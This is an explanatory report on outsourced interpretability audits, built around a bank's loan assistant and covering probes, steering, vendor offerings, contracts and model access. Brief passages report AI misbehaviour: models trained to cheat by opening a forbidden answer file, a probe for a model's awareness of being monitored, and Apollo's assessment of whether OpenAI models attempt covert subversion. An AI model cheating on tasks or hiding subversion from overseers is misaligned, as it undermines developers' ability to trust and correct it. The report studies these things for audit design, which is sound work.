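# Outsourced interpretability audits of AI models: independence, evidence and confidentiality

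## What an interpretability audit is and who takes part

In an interpretability audit, an auditor examines an AI model's internal computations to support or reject a stated claim about the model. In an outsourced audit, the auditor is an outside firm that works for a fee. The methods come mostly from mechanistic interpretability, which *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes as the search for algorithmic explanations of what happens inside neural networks. Most testing of AI models is black-box testing, in which the tester sends in inputs and scores the outputs. In white-box testing, the tester can also see all the computation in between. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues for white-box testing on the grounds that a model can give the right answer for a bad reason, so a good result deserves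 more confidence when the tester also knows the mechanism behind it.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications and recommend approval or refusal, and wants to know whether the model uses the applicant's nationality. Even if the bank deletes the nationality box from the form, the model could still use nationality indirectly, because a name, a place of birth or a foreign university can indicate it. In a simulation in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), loan profiles signalled race only through proxies such as the applicant's alma mater, and at least three of five open-source models still quoted Black and white applicants different interest rates.

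### Audit, evaluation, red-teaming and consulting

An examination becomes an audit when the auditor reaches a conclusion against a stated criterion. Accountants have defined this process in the most detail. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is a national edition of the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. Under this standard, a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion, which is meant to raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for what is examined. The criteria are the benchmarks for the conclusion, and without suitable criteria each reader can interpret it differently. The standard gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one assessor might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases.

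The bank has the same difficulty with the word "uses". It could mean that changing only the nationality changes the recommendation. It could also mean that the model carries an internal signal for nationality that can change the recommendation, whether or not it normally does. A model can meet the second definition without meeting the first. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a preliminary draft written in a personal capacity, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann gave Google's Gemma-3-12B model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. The model approved applications with White-associated and Black-associated names at nearly the same rate, 27.27% and 27.13% respectively. Yet when the researchers amplified the internal difference between the two groups, they could turn almost all of a sample of approvals into refusals.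 The model would pass under the first definition of "uses" and might well fail under the second, so the bank has to choose a definition before anyone examines the model.

"Evaluation" is a wider term than "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, and reserves "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. In *Audit Cards* (2025), an evaluation is the assessment inside an audit, and the audit is the formal process an organisation conducts around it. A table of approval rates by nationality is therefore an evaluation, and it becomes part of an audit once an identified firm compares it with the bank's criterion and signs a conclusion.

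*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) defines red-teaming as flagging vulnerabilities in a target system, uses a banking chatbot as its worked example, and names the share of attacks that succeed as the standard measure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) follows the US cybersecurity agency CISA in treating it as one part of a larger programme of testing and validation. A red team at the bank would try to write instructions that make the assistant discriminate. Tripathy and Buckmann ran a search of this kind, using a second language model to propose the instructions. One run found a prompt that never mentioned race but under which the approval rate was 37.6% for White-associated names and 10.0% for Black-associated ones. One such prompt proves that a weakness exists, but a week of failed attempts proves much less, because the next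 attempt might succeed and nobody has said how many failed attempts would count as a pass.

In a consulting engagement, the vendor advises the bank on how to improve the assistant, for example by dropping certain training records or suppressing an internal signal. The vendor may use the same instruments as an auditor, but the work has a different purpose and different readers. Under the accounting standard, consulting work is generally only for the client's use and benefit, and the client and practitioner agree on its scope. An agreed-upon-procedures engagement falls between consulting and an audit. The practitioner performs tests that the client has specified and reports the factual findings without a conclusion. An example of such a finding, with invented numbers, is "We trained a probe on layer 24 and it identified nationality in 91% of cases." The reader must then decide whether the assistant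 is acceptable.

The term "audit" has no uniform meaning, so a buyer cannot rely on a contract's title. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish audits, which look back at outcomes and find fault, from assurance, which also covers the processes behind the outcomes, continues throughout a system's life and aims at improvement. An accountant would call some of that improvement work consulting. It is safer to check whether the contract specifies the criterion and promises a stated conclusion.

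### What each tool would show the bank

A language model computes its output using weights, which are billions of numbers that training has fixed and that stay the same for every applicant. Activations are the intermediate values it produces while processing a particular application. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, 48 in Gemma-3-12B. After each layer, every token has its own list of activations. Tripathy and Buckmann read the list at the last token before the decision, because information from the name, income and credit score accumulates there. An auditor of the loan assistant would probably start in the same place. The weights alone reveal very little about nationality, since nobody can work out a lending policy by reading billions of numbers. The auditor needs them to run the model, observe it and intervene partway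 through its computation.

A probe is a small classifier that the auditor trains on activations. For the bank, the auditor would take several thousand applications for which nationality is on record, store the activations at some layer, and fit a simple formula, often a logistic regression. The formula multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the applicant is a foreign national. The auditor then tests the formula on applications that weren't used to fit it. If it does much better than chance, the activations at that layer carry information about nationality.

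Finding that information in the model does not show that the recommendation depends on it. The model might carry it only because the reply letter has to address the applicant properly. The formula might also track something correlated with nationality, such as a short credit history. Lan and colleagues describe mistaking correlation for cause as the characteristic pitfall of probing, and they recommend following the probe with an experiment that changes the model's activations.

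A probe also finds only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder works without labels, which is the contrast that *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) draws between the two methods. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations, *h*, as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of features:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

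Each *d* is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the activations. Each *f* measures how strong that feature is on the given text, and nearly all of the *f*s are zero. A person or another model then reads the passages on which a feature is strong and names it. In the loan assistant, the auditor might find a feature that is strong on visas and foreign passports, or one for regular transfers abroad, which nobody at the bank had considered as a proxy. The names are guesses, though, and a feature called "foreign passport" may stay at zero on some applications that mention one. Finding no suspect features also doesn't show that the model is unbiased. For example, Tripathy and Buckmann found no race-related features with sparse autoencoders in the same model whose decisions they had been able to reverse.

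Probes and sparse autoencoders leave the computation as it was, so they cannot establish what causes the recommendation. Activation patching intervenes. The auditor prepares two applications that are identical except for nationality; by convention one is the "clean" input and the other the "corrupted" one. The auditor runs the model on the clean application and stores the activations, then runs it on the corrupted application, and at one chosen point overwrites the activations with the stored ones. The effect of the swap is

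Δ = *F*(corrupted run with the patch) − *F*(corrupted run without it)

where *F* could be the model's score for "approve" minus its score for "refuse". A large Δ suggests that the chosen point helps to carry the difference in nationality through to the recommendation. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the usual routine, which is to repeat the swap at every layer and see where the clean behaviour returns.

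Patching does not show whether the result holds for pairs or scores other than those the auditor chose. Also, if the bank's assistant already gives both applications the same score, swapping a whole layer has no gap to close and Δ is zero. The auditor then has to patch smaller components one at a time, in case one pushes towards refusal while another cancels it out.

Steering comes at the question from the other side. The auditor averages the difference in activations between foreign and domestic applicants across many matched pairs, which gives a direction *μ*, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

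*h* becomes *h* + *α* × *μ*

The number *α* sets the strength of the push. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts such pushes among the most direct ways to find out whether a feature influences a behaviour or merely accompanies it, and *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) bases a complete bias audit on them. At the bank, the auditor would push approved domestic applications in the "foreign" direction and count how many turn into refusals. The auditor would also need a control, because a hard enough push in any direction may disturb a model. Tripathy and Buckmann built their control directions from pairs of names within the same racial group, and these flipped far fewer decisions.

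A positive result would show the bank that the assistant contains a nationality signal that can change its recommendations, but not that the signal does so in ordinary use. The auditor changes the signal artificially, and at the strengths used in the mortgage experiment, up to 40 times the average difference, the change may be far larger than any a real applicant's file produces.

### The four parties

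The client commissions the audit and usually pays for it. The vendor is the outside firm that carries it out. The model owner controls the weights and decides who may inspect them. A relying party is anyone who acts on the result without having taken part, such as a bank's supervisor, insurer or customer.

These roles correspond fairly closely to the accountants' engaging party, practitioner, responsible party and intended users. Under the standard in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, the practitioner can hold none of the other roles. The responsible party may also be the engaging party, so an owner may pay for an audit of its own model. It may also be one of the intended users, but ordinarily not the only one. If nobody else will read the report, the practitioner and responsible party can still agree to apply the standard's principles, but the report must then restrict its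 use to the responsible party. The correspondence is weakest for a bank that rents its model, because the bank is responsible for its lending decisions and the provider is responsible for the weights. "Responsible party" could mean either of them until the contract defines it.

Legislators have begun to define the auditor's role as well. In a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill AB 1405, an "AI auditor" is a person or firm that assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party, and a "covered audit" is one that a state statute requires. Under that wording, a vendor working for the bank would be an AI auditor, but its audit would be a covered audit only if a state statute required it. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported in September that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills on third-party audits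 and independent assessments of AI systems.

### Four ownership situations

In the simplest case, the bank owns its model, having trained it in-house or bought the weights outright, so the client is also the model owner. The bank can give the vendor access to the weights, the training records and its staff's notes without asking anyone, and the audit can in principle use every tool described above. The relying party is most likely the supervisor or the bank's board.

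Many banks would start instead from an open-weight model, whose weights are published for anyone to copy, and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own loan files. The bank controls its copy and can give the vendor access to it, but cannot supply the original developer's training data or explain the developer's choices. The vendor can run the same tests on the published model and the bank's version to see whether a nationality signal was already present or developed during fine-tuning. Auditing only the published model would not be enough, because fine-tuning can introduce bias. Tripathy and Buckmann produced a consistently biased mortgage model by training 5,888 of 12 billion parameters on 500 pairs of applications, at a computing cost of less than a dollar.

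If the bank rents a closed model through an API, which accepts and returns text, the provider still owns the model and keeps the weights. All four tools need activations, so the vendor needs the provider's consent to use them. Without it, the bank can buy a black-box evaluation but not an interpretability audit. The vendor might offer to study a similar open-weight model, but the findings would be about that model rather than the one the bank rents. The vendor still needs consent if the bank fine-tunes the model through the provider's own service, as long as the adjusted weights stay on the provider's machines. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit of a company building on a frontier model, meaning one at or near the state of the art, is fully credible only if someone has audited the frontier model too.

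In the remaining case, the model owner commissions the audit and decides what access to give. The owner is typically a developer that wants to show customers or regulators that its model is sound. The bank is only a relying party. It did not choose the vendor or the claim, and the claim may have nothing to do with lending. For example, a loan department learns very little about how a model treats nationality from an audit which concludes that the model does not conceal its goals from users. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information.

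Anyone who commissions such an audit, or is asked to rely on one, faces three questions. The first is whether the auditor can be trusted, given who chose it and who pays it. The second is whether the evidence supports the claim, since a probe, a patch and a steering experiment each test something narrower than what the bank asked. The third is who may see what, since the provider wants to protect its weights, the bank its applicants' files and the vendor its methods, while the supervisor has only the report.

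## What vendors sell and what the client receives

Goodfire, a San Francisco company, sells interpretability software and research services, and it mostly advertises help with building better models. Aletheia, apparently a one-person venture in London, advertises something much closer to the audit the bank wants, but it has not disclosed any client for whom it has completed one.

### Goodfire's products and prices

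Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported in February that the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire had raised $50 million in an earlier round, and Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* lists the model developer Anthropic among the investors.

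Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 as a hosted interface to two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire had already trained sparse autoencoders for both, so a customer could send in text, see which features were strong and turn them up or down. In one launch example, a financial sentiment classifier reached 75% accuracy using only three features. At that stage, the bank could have used Ember to learn something about a published Llama model, but not about its own fine-tuned copy. Goodfire later extended Ember to a wide range of models. Its early users included Apollo Research, so an auditor may depend on another vendor's tools. A client should therefore ask whose autoencoders and feature labels an audit will use.

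A newer platform, Silico, is for teams that train or fine-tune models. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* offers early access to it and describes an AI agent, the "model neuroscientist", that plans experiments, runs them and returns the results. Silico includes a "health check" for faults such as undertraining or a layer that lets too little information through. These are faults in how well the model has learned, so a model could pass the check and still use nationality. Goodfire also claims that Silico can show when predictions depend on spurious correlations, which is closer to the bank's question, but it gives no error rate for this.

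Silico costs enterprise customers $1,000 per seat per month, according to Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He says that Goodfire's other kind of engagement, in which its research engineers work directly with the client, can easily reach seven figures. One Silico seat would cost the bank $12,000 a year, but the analysis would be in-house, because the bank's own staff would have to choose the claim, check the agent's experiments and write the conclusion. Working directly with Goodfire's engineers would bring in outside experts, but Goodfire might not accept the work. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes the company as selective and interested mainly in teams that build high-stakes or frontier systems.

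Goodfire's evidence for its services is largely its own reports. One of these, *Understand and debug your AI model*, claims a 58% cut in one language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), with no loss on standard benchmarks. It also describes tracing a robot's unstable behaviour to brittle internal features, the kind of diagnostic work an auditor might do. It gives no figures for how reliable that diagnosis was.

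### Two documented engagements

Rakuten, a Japanese technology group, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from the messages that users send to its AI agent. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), written by staff of both companies, describes the project. They ran each message through a small second model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the model that answers the user. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the small model's middle layers, then trained a probe on the autoencoder's features to classify each token as personal data or not. To protect users' privacy, they trained the probe only on synthetic messages, but tested it on both synthetic and real ones.

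The probe reached an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the team simply asked the same small model to find the personal data. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are personal data, with recall, the share of personal data that the probe flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A client needs to see precision and recall as well as the F1 score that combines them. A probe with 98% precision and 94% recall has an F1 of about 96%, and so does one with 94% precision and 98% recall. Out of 1,000 pieces of personal data, the first probe would miss about 60 and the second about 20.

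Goodfire also reports that the probe cost 10 to 500 times less than using large commercial models that performed comparably. However, the team fine-tuned an even smaller model for the task that was cheaper than the probe, matched its recall on exact matches and had higher recall when partial matches counted. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings.

Rakuten received a monitor and deployed it. This was not an audit, because nobody tested a claim about the model that answers Rakuten's users. The monitor is a probe that reads the activations of a different model, and it shows nothing about how the main model works.

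Goodfire's work for Prima Mente came closer to the bank's question. Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, had built a model called Pleiades that could detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, but the company did not know which signals the model used. Goodfire's researchers joined Prima Mente's team as it finished training the model, according to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer that feeds the disease classifier and ranked the features using gradients, which estimate how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance and that all nine were strongly correlated with DNA fragment length.

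The researchers then built a much simpler classifier from fragment-length statistics, using data from 81 people, and tested it on 25 people from another study. It scored an AUROC of 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A rival classifier based on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier research had linked to the disease, scored 0.55, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.79. Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better, but the intervals overlap widely and 25 people are too few to be sure. The result supports the idea that fragment length carries information about the disease. It is only indirect evidence that Pleiades relies on fragment length, because the test used the new classifier.

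Prima Mente wanted biomarkers to test in its laboratory and ideas for improving its model, so this was a discovery and design project. An audit would have started from a claim, for example that Pleiades does not rely on differences in how the samples were collected. Goodfire could not have confirmed that claim from this analysis, since its researchers state that they cannot tell whether fragment length reflects the disease or an artefact of data collection.

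### An advertised audit, step by step

Vendors have published very few commercial interpretability audits in full, and neither Goodfire project produced one. Aletheia, which offers to audit models that analyse pathology slides, has a specimen report on its website. Aletheia's *Know what your model is actually doing* names no founder, company or client. Its *Experiment Walkthrough* (2026) is by one unnamed developer, who calls the work so far a "demonstration audit" and lists pilot audits of real vendors' models as a next step.

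The specimen is almost certainly a mock-up. It has a reference number, is dated March 2026 and recommends holding back a lung-cancer classifier built on a model called Prov-GigaPath. But the walkthrough, also from March, lists Prov-GigaPath among the models still to be studied and presents the reporting screens as a product prototype. The specimen also gives 0.04% as the average effect of its control tests in one place and as the largest effect in another.

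Aletheia divides the audit into six steps:

| Step | What Aletheia offers to do | Advertised time |
|---|---|---|
| Intake and scoping | Define the safety claim, confirm access to the model and check that the test data are broad enough | 0.5–1 day |
| Extraction | Run the test data through the model and store activations from chosen layers | Hours |
| Feature discovery | Train sparse autoencoders on the stored activations | Hours to days |
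| Triage | Sort the features into biological signals and artefacts of slide preparation | 1–2 days |
| Causal validation | Set chosen features to zero and measure the effect | 1–3 days |
| Evidence pack | Assemble the findings, stability tests and regulatory notes for human sign-off | Under 1 day |

According to the website, the whole process takes less than a week, but the maximum times for each step add up to more than that. The mock-up adds six stress tests, such as checking whether accuracy holds up on slides from another site, and ends with a release decision. An ML lead, a quality-assurance reviewer, a regulatory partner and a founder or product owner sign off, but no auditor signs a conclusion.

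Aletheia also sells the audit as a way to meet the EU AI Act, but it gives the start date of the relevant duties as August 2026 on its website and August 2027 in the walkthrough. Both dates are now wrong. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The developer has completed one experiment, which Aletheia's *Mechanistic Interpretability Audit* (2026) presents as an audit report. The experiment used Phikon-v2, a pathology model from the company Owkin, and 9,999 small images of colorectal tissue. The developer used an autoencoder to express the model's 1,024 activations for each image as a combination of 4,096 features. The developer classed 410 features as biological, because they tracked the type of tissue and not its colour, and 1,674 as artefacts, because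 they tracked colour and staining, which vary between laboratories. The walkthrough also reports that 258 features met both thresholds, which contradicts the website's claim that each feature maps to a single concept.

For the causal step, the developer took 79 features of each kind and trained a probe to name the tissue from them. Its accuracy was:

| Features available to the probe | Accuracy |
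|---|---|
| Both sets | 97.8% |
| Biological features alone | 97.0% |
| Staining features alone | 91.2% |
| Both sets, then staining features set to zero | 87.9% |
| Both sets, then biological features set to zero | 48.1% |

Aletheia concludes that the biological features are necessary, because accuracy falls to 48.1% without them. But a probe given only the staining features reached 91.2%. The likely explanation is that the developer trained that probe from scratch on the staining features, whereas the 48.1% comes from a probe that was trained on both sets and then lost one. If so, the drop shows only that the second probe had come to depend on the biological features. The auditor added that probe, and it is not part of Phikon-v2.

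In a follow-up, the developer removed features from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activations and measured accuracy again. Accuracy was 99.25% with nothing removed, 99.10% without the biological set, 99.30% without the staining set and 99.20% without a random set. Aletheia interprets these figures in the walkthrough as proof that the staining shortcut is part of the model's representation, and in the report as proof that the autoencoder is faithful. A simpler reading is that the remaining features contain the same information, so removing 79 features makes almost no difference.

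The stability test is close to circular. The developer picked the staining features for their correlation with colour, then sorted the images into two groups by colour and found that these features shifted between the groups nearly four times as much as the biological ones.

The walkthrough lists several limits, including that it used a single dataset and had no pathologists to check the labels. The computing cost less than £10, but a real audit would probably cost far more, mainly because of experts' time and the work of getting access to a client's model.

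### What the client can check

A client may receive a feature inventory, a probe, the results of causal tests, a monitor or a set of recommended fixes. Some engagements will produce several of these.

A feature inventory lists the features the vendor found, with a name and examples for each. The bank can check the names without knowing anything about neural networks. Its loan officers could read a sample of the passages on which a feature is strong, write down what the passages have in common, and only then see the vendor's label. They should also read passages on which the feature is weak, to see whether it misses obvious examples. The bank should ask how much of the inventory remains unexplained. In the Phikon-v2 experiment, more than 40% of the features belonged to neither of Aletheia's two main groups.

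Along with a probe, the client should receive its false-alarm and miss rates on data the vendor did not use for training. Even excellent rates can mislead. *Probing is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a probe meant to detect whether a model was aware of being monitored. Its AUROC was 1.00, but fell to 0.50 when the author deleted a single tag from the prompt. Deleting a random stretch of the same length made little difference, so the probe had learned to recognise the tag. The bank could run the same test by removing standard phrases from its application forms one at a time.

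For causal tests, the bank needs the result and strength of every intervention, including the controls. It should also check which output the vendor measured. The loan assistant's recommendation affects applicants, but a change in the accuracy of the vendor's own probe, as in Aletheia's experiment, may have no effect on them. It helps if the vendor sets the pass mark in advance. Aletheia's developer has also published AutoMechInterp, an open-source framework that applies fixed pass-or-fail rules, so the same evidence always gets the same verdict. According to its documentation, a pass does not by itself prove that an explanation is true.

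A monitor keeps running after the vendor has left. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes monitoring probes that check for requests to help with cyberattacks and reports that Google uses them in the public versions of Gemini. The bank should test a monitor on its own files, at full length, because length alone can make a probe less reliable. Goodfire and Rakuten cut messages into pieces of at most 128 tokens partly for this reason. If the monitor reads the loan assistant's own activations, the bank should also repeat the test each time it fine-tunes the assistant, because fine-tuning can change them.

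Evidence for a recommended fix should compare the model before and after the change, using cases the vendor did not choose and a model of similar size to the client's. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth) describes an experiment in which Goodfire's researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training taught the models to look at the answers almost every time, so the researchers used a probe to penalise cheating during training. Goodfire says this sharply reduces the tendency to cheat, but has tested it only on models about one three-hundredth the size of the largest systems. A vendor that sells both diagnoses and fixes also has an interest in finding faults.

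### What the contract commits the vendor to

Goodfire's standard terms, its *Master Services Agreement*, describe services that help customers "understand, test, evaluate, improve, steer, adapt, monitor, align" their models, but do not mention audits. Goodfire provides the services "as is" and disclaims all warranties, including any that the results will be accurate, complete or free of errors. If Silico's agent wrongly reported that nationality had no effect on the loan assistant, the bank would have no warranty to rely on.

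Goodfire also excludes liability for lost profits, damage to reputation and indirect losses, and caps its total liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event that led to the claim. For a bank with ten Silico seats at $1,000 each per month, the cap would be $120,000 after a full year, or $20,000 if the bank paid monthly and the fault occurred after two months. Goodfire's separate indemnity covers intellectual-property claims but not mistaken findings.

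The bank can negotiate different terms in the order form, the document that specifies each purchase, which prevails over the standard terms where they conflict. For an audit, the order form should state the criterion and the promised conclusion. It should also settle what the bank may keep and show to others. Under the standard terms, the bank may use the services only for internal business purposes. It owns the software's output but must delete or return any Goodfire intellectual property when the contract ends. A probe that Goodfire's engineers built for the bank could arguably count as either output or Goodfire intellectual property.

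When an accountant signs a conclusion under the international assurance standard, the evidence must support it and outside readers are meant to rely on it. The conclusion is not a guarantee, and the accountant's contract may also cap liability, but a supervisor can see what the accountant concluded and hold a named firm to a professional standard. Goodfire's standard agreement requires no such conclusion, and it binds and benefits only Goodfire, its customer and their successors. The bank could ask for a signed conclusion in an order form, but Goodfire's disclaimer of accuracy would still apply unless the order form also overrode it.

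## Setting the question and obtaining access to the model

The bank worries that its loan assistant treats foreign applicants unfairly. Nobody can test this claim until the bank specifies which applications count, what the assistant would have to do differently, how often, and what result would show that the worry is unfounded. The bank should settle these points before it asks anyone for access, because some versions of the question need only the assistant's recommendations and others need its activations.

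### From a worry to a testable claim

One testable version is that, among the personal-loan applications the bank received from January to June 2026, changing the applicant's nationality and the details that indicate it changes the assistant's recommendation in fewer than 0.5% of cases. This version defines the set of inputs and a threshold. The bank has to choose the threshold as a matter of policy, since the vendor cannot work it out from the model. The bank also has to list the details that indicate nationality. If the list covers names and places of birth but leaves out foreign universities, an assistant that relies on the university will pass the test.

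The claim also needs a result that would refute it. Suppose the vendor draws 600 applications at random and prepares a copy of each in which only nationality and the listed details differ. If the true rate of changed recommendations were 0.5%, the chance of seeing no changes at all would be

0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so 600 pairs without a change are reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. At the same true rate, seven or more changes would occur only about 3% of the time, so the bank could treat seven as refuting the claim. Between one and six changes would leave the matter open. The contract should specify how many more pairs the vendor tests in that case, because a vendor that decides after seeing the results can stop whenever they suit the client.

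Most applicants are clearly creditworthy or clearly not, and nationality is most likely to change the decision in borderline cases. If one application in ten is borderline, a rate of 0.4% overall could mean 4% among borderline applicants, and the claim would still be true. The bank can set a separate threshold for this group and sample more applicants from it.

A claim about the model's internals needs the same parts. An example is "Adding the average difference in activations between foreign and domestic applicants, at its natural size, turns no more than 1% of approvals into refusals, beyond what control directions of the same size do." The natural size corresponds to setting *α* to 1 in a steering experiment. An excess over the controls that is clearly above 1% would refute the claim. Without the limit on size, a vendor could refute almost any such claim by adding a larger multiple of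 the difference.

The bank could also claim that the assistant has no internal signal for nationality. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, some of them at Apollo Research, give a similar example in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), in which an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. If a classifier cannot tell conservative from liberal users by the model's internal representations, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of sample replies. However, another classifier might succeed. The bank's claim is probably also too strict, since the assistant may have a harmless use for nationality.

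Some claims in real engagements are more testable than others. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo Research agreed to assess at OpenAI in November 2026. One is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion, or covertly working against their developers, during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would refute this. Another is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. No result can count against that claim until someone specifies a monitor and a detection rate.

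### Who must consent

The four ownership situations differ in who can say yes and in what the vendor can then inspect.

| Situation | Who must consent | Terms to check | What the vendor can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank owns the model | The bank | The bank's duties to applicants whose files the vendor will see | Weights, activations, training data, code and staff |
| The bank has fine-tuned an open-weight model | The bank, within the limits of the licence | The developer's licence, especially on forbidden uses and on passing copies to others | Weights and activations of both versions, and the bank's own training data |
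| The bank rents a closed model | The provider, for anything beyond ordinary use | The API terms, especially on reverse engineering | Inputs and outputs, and sometimes the probabilities of output tokens |
| The owner commissions the audit | The owner | The owner's contract with the vendor | Whatever the owner grants; the bank sees only the report |

The bank still has duties to loan applicants even though it owns the model. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) uses loan recommendations as its example of an evaluation that might need applicants' personal data. It suggests collecting less data and obscuring sensitive details before storing it.

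Some developers of open-weight models use a standard software licence such as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone run, study and modify the model. Others write their own licence, with a list of forbidden uses. Running a probe on the bank's copy is unlikely to breach either kind of licence, but sending the vendor the modified weights might, because the licence may treat this as distribution and attach conditions to it. The bank can avoid this risk by having the vendor work on the bank's machines.

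API terms tend to be stricter and commonly forbid reverse engineering. The NTIA lists liability for breaching contracts or circumventing terms of service among the main risks to outside researchers. Providers have reasons for such terms, since people can use an API alone to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data or copy its abilities into another model (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). Thousands of nearly identical loan applications might look like such an attempt, so the bank should get written permission before testing.

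A rented model may also change during the audit. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have updated models mid-evaluation, which invalidated earlier results, and have switched to weaker versions without notice when demand was high. The claim should therefore identify the model's version, its instructions and any filters around it. The vendor can also submit a fixed set of applications at the start and end of the audit and compare the answers. This will catch large changes but may miss small ones.

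If the owner commissions the audit, the bank neither consents to it nor negotiates its terms. It can still ask which claim the vendor tested, on what inputs and with what access. Without those facts, it cannot tell whether the conclusion applies to its own use of the model.

### Why a stand-in does not settle the question

An open-weight stand-in has different weights from the closed model it replaces, and probably different training data, so a nationality signal in one may be missing, weaker or in a different place in the other.

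Goyal, Cen and Ho trained probes to detect lies from the text of a model's replies, and the results differed widely between models. The average AUROC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but only 0.78 for a Mistral model. Full access to the internal layers raised the AUROC by 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for the Mistral model. A vendor that had practised on Gemma would have underestimated how much it needed the Mistral model's internals. The models tested were all open-weight and of the same general type, and nobody outside the provider can check whether a closed model resembles any of them more closely than they resemble each other.

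A vendor can still use a stand-in to find things to test. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model, then transferred them. A vendor could similarly search an open model for phrases that make it refuse foreign applicants and try them on the rented one. If a phrase works there, the bank has a finding about the model it uses, but if none works, it has learned very little, because the rented model may have different weaknesses.

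### Who pays if the material was not the client's to share

Suppose the bank holds a copy of some weights under a contract that forbids sharing them, and it uploads them to Goodfire's platform anyway. Goodfire's standard terms define "Customer Data" to include any information, data or other content that a customer submits through the services, which probably covers weights. If the owner then sues Goodfire, claiming that this data infringes or misappropriates its intellectual property, the terms require the bank to cover Goodfire's losses, including reasonable legal fees. Goodfire can choose whether the bank handles the defence, and the bank cannot settle a claim against Goodfire without Goodfire's consent.

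Goodfire also indemnifies the bank, but that indemnity would not cover a lawsuit over the weights. It covers claims that Goodfire's own services infringe US intellectual property, and it excludes infringement that arises from Customer Data or third-party products. The bank's indemnity to Goodfire is not limited to US rights, and the cap on Goodfire's liability does not limit what the bank owes, so the bank could have to pay the full cost of such a lawsuit.

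The bank also indemnifies Goodfire against claims arising from using the services with technology that Goodfire neither provided nor authorised in writing. This wording could cover an open-weight model the bank brings, even if the model's licence allows the audit.

This arrangement makes some sense, because the bank knows what it agreed to with the model's owner and Goodfire may not. But it means the bank should get the owner's written consent before it uploads anything. The bank should also list the model and the data in the order form as authorised material, and try to negotiate a cap on its own liability.

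### The case for deeper access

Besides black-box and white-box access, Casper and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Grey-box access gives the auditor a limited view of the model's internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. "De facto white-box" access lets the auditor run any process on the model but not copy its weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, including code, training data and internal test results.

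Their main objection to black-box testing is that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out without further assumptions. Any conclusion from the bank's 600 pairs assumes that future applications will resemble those from January to June. Even if they do, the pairs can support only a claim about a rate. If one application in 10,000 contained a phrase that triggered a refusal, the vendor would probably never see it. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

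White-box access makes searches more efficient because an auditor with gradients can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output furthest towards refusal, whereas a black-box auditor has to estimate this from many queries. A white-box auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether unwanted behaviour returns easily, or test the model without its filters. At the bank, a filter that removes nationality from applications could hide a bias that would reappear if the filter missed an unusual document.

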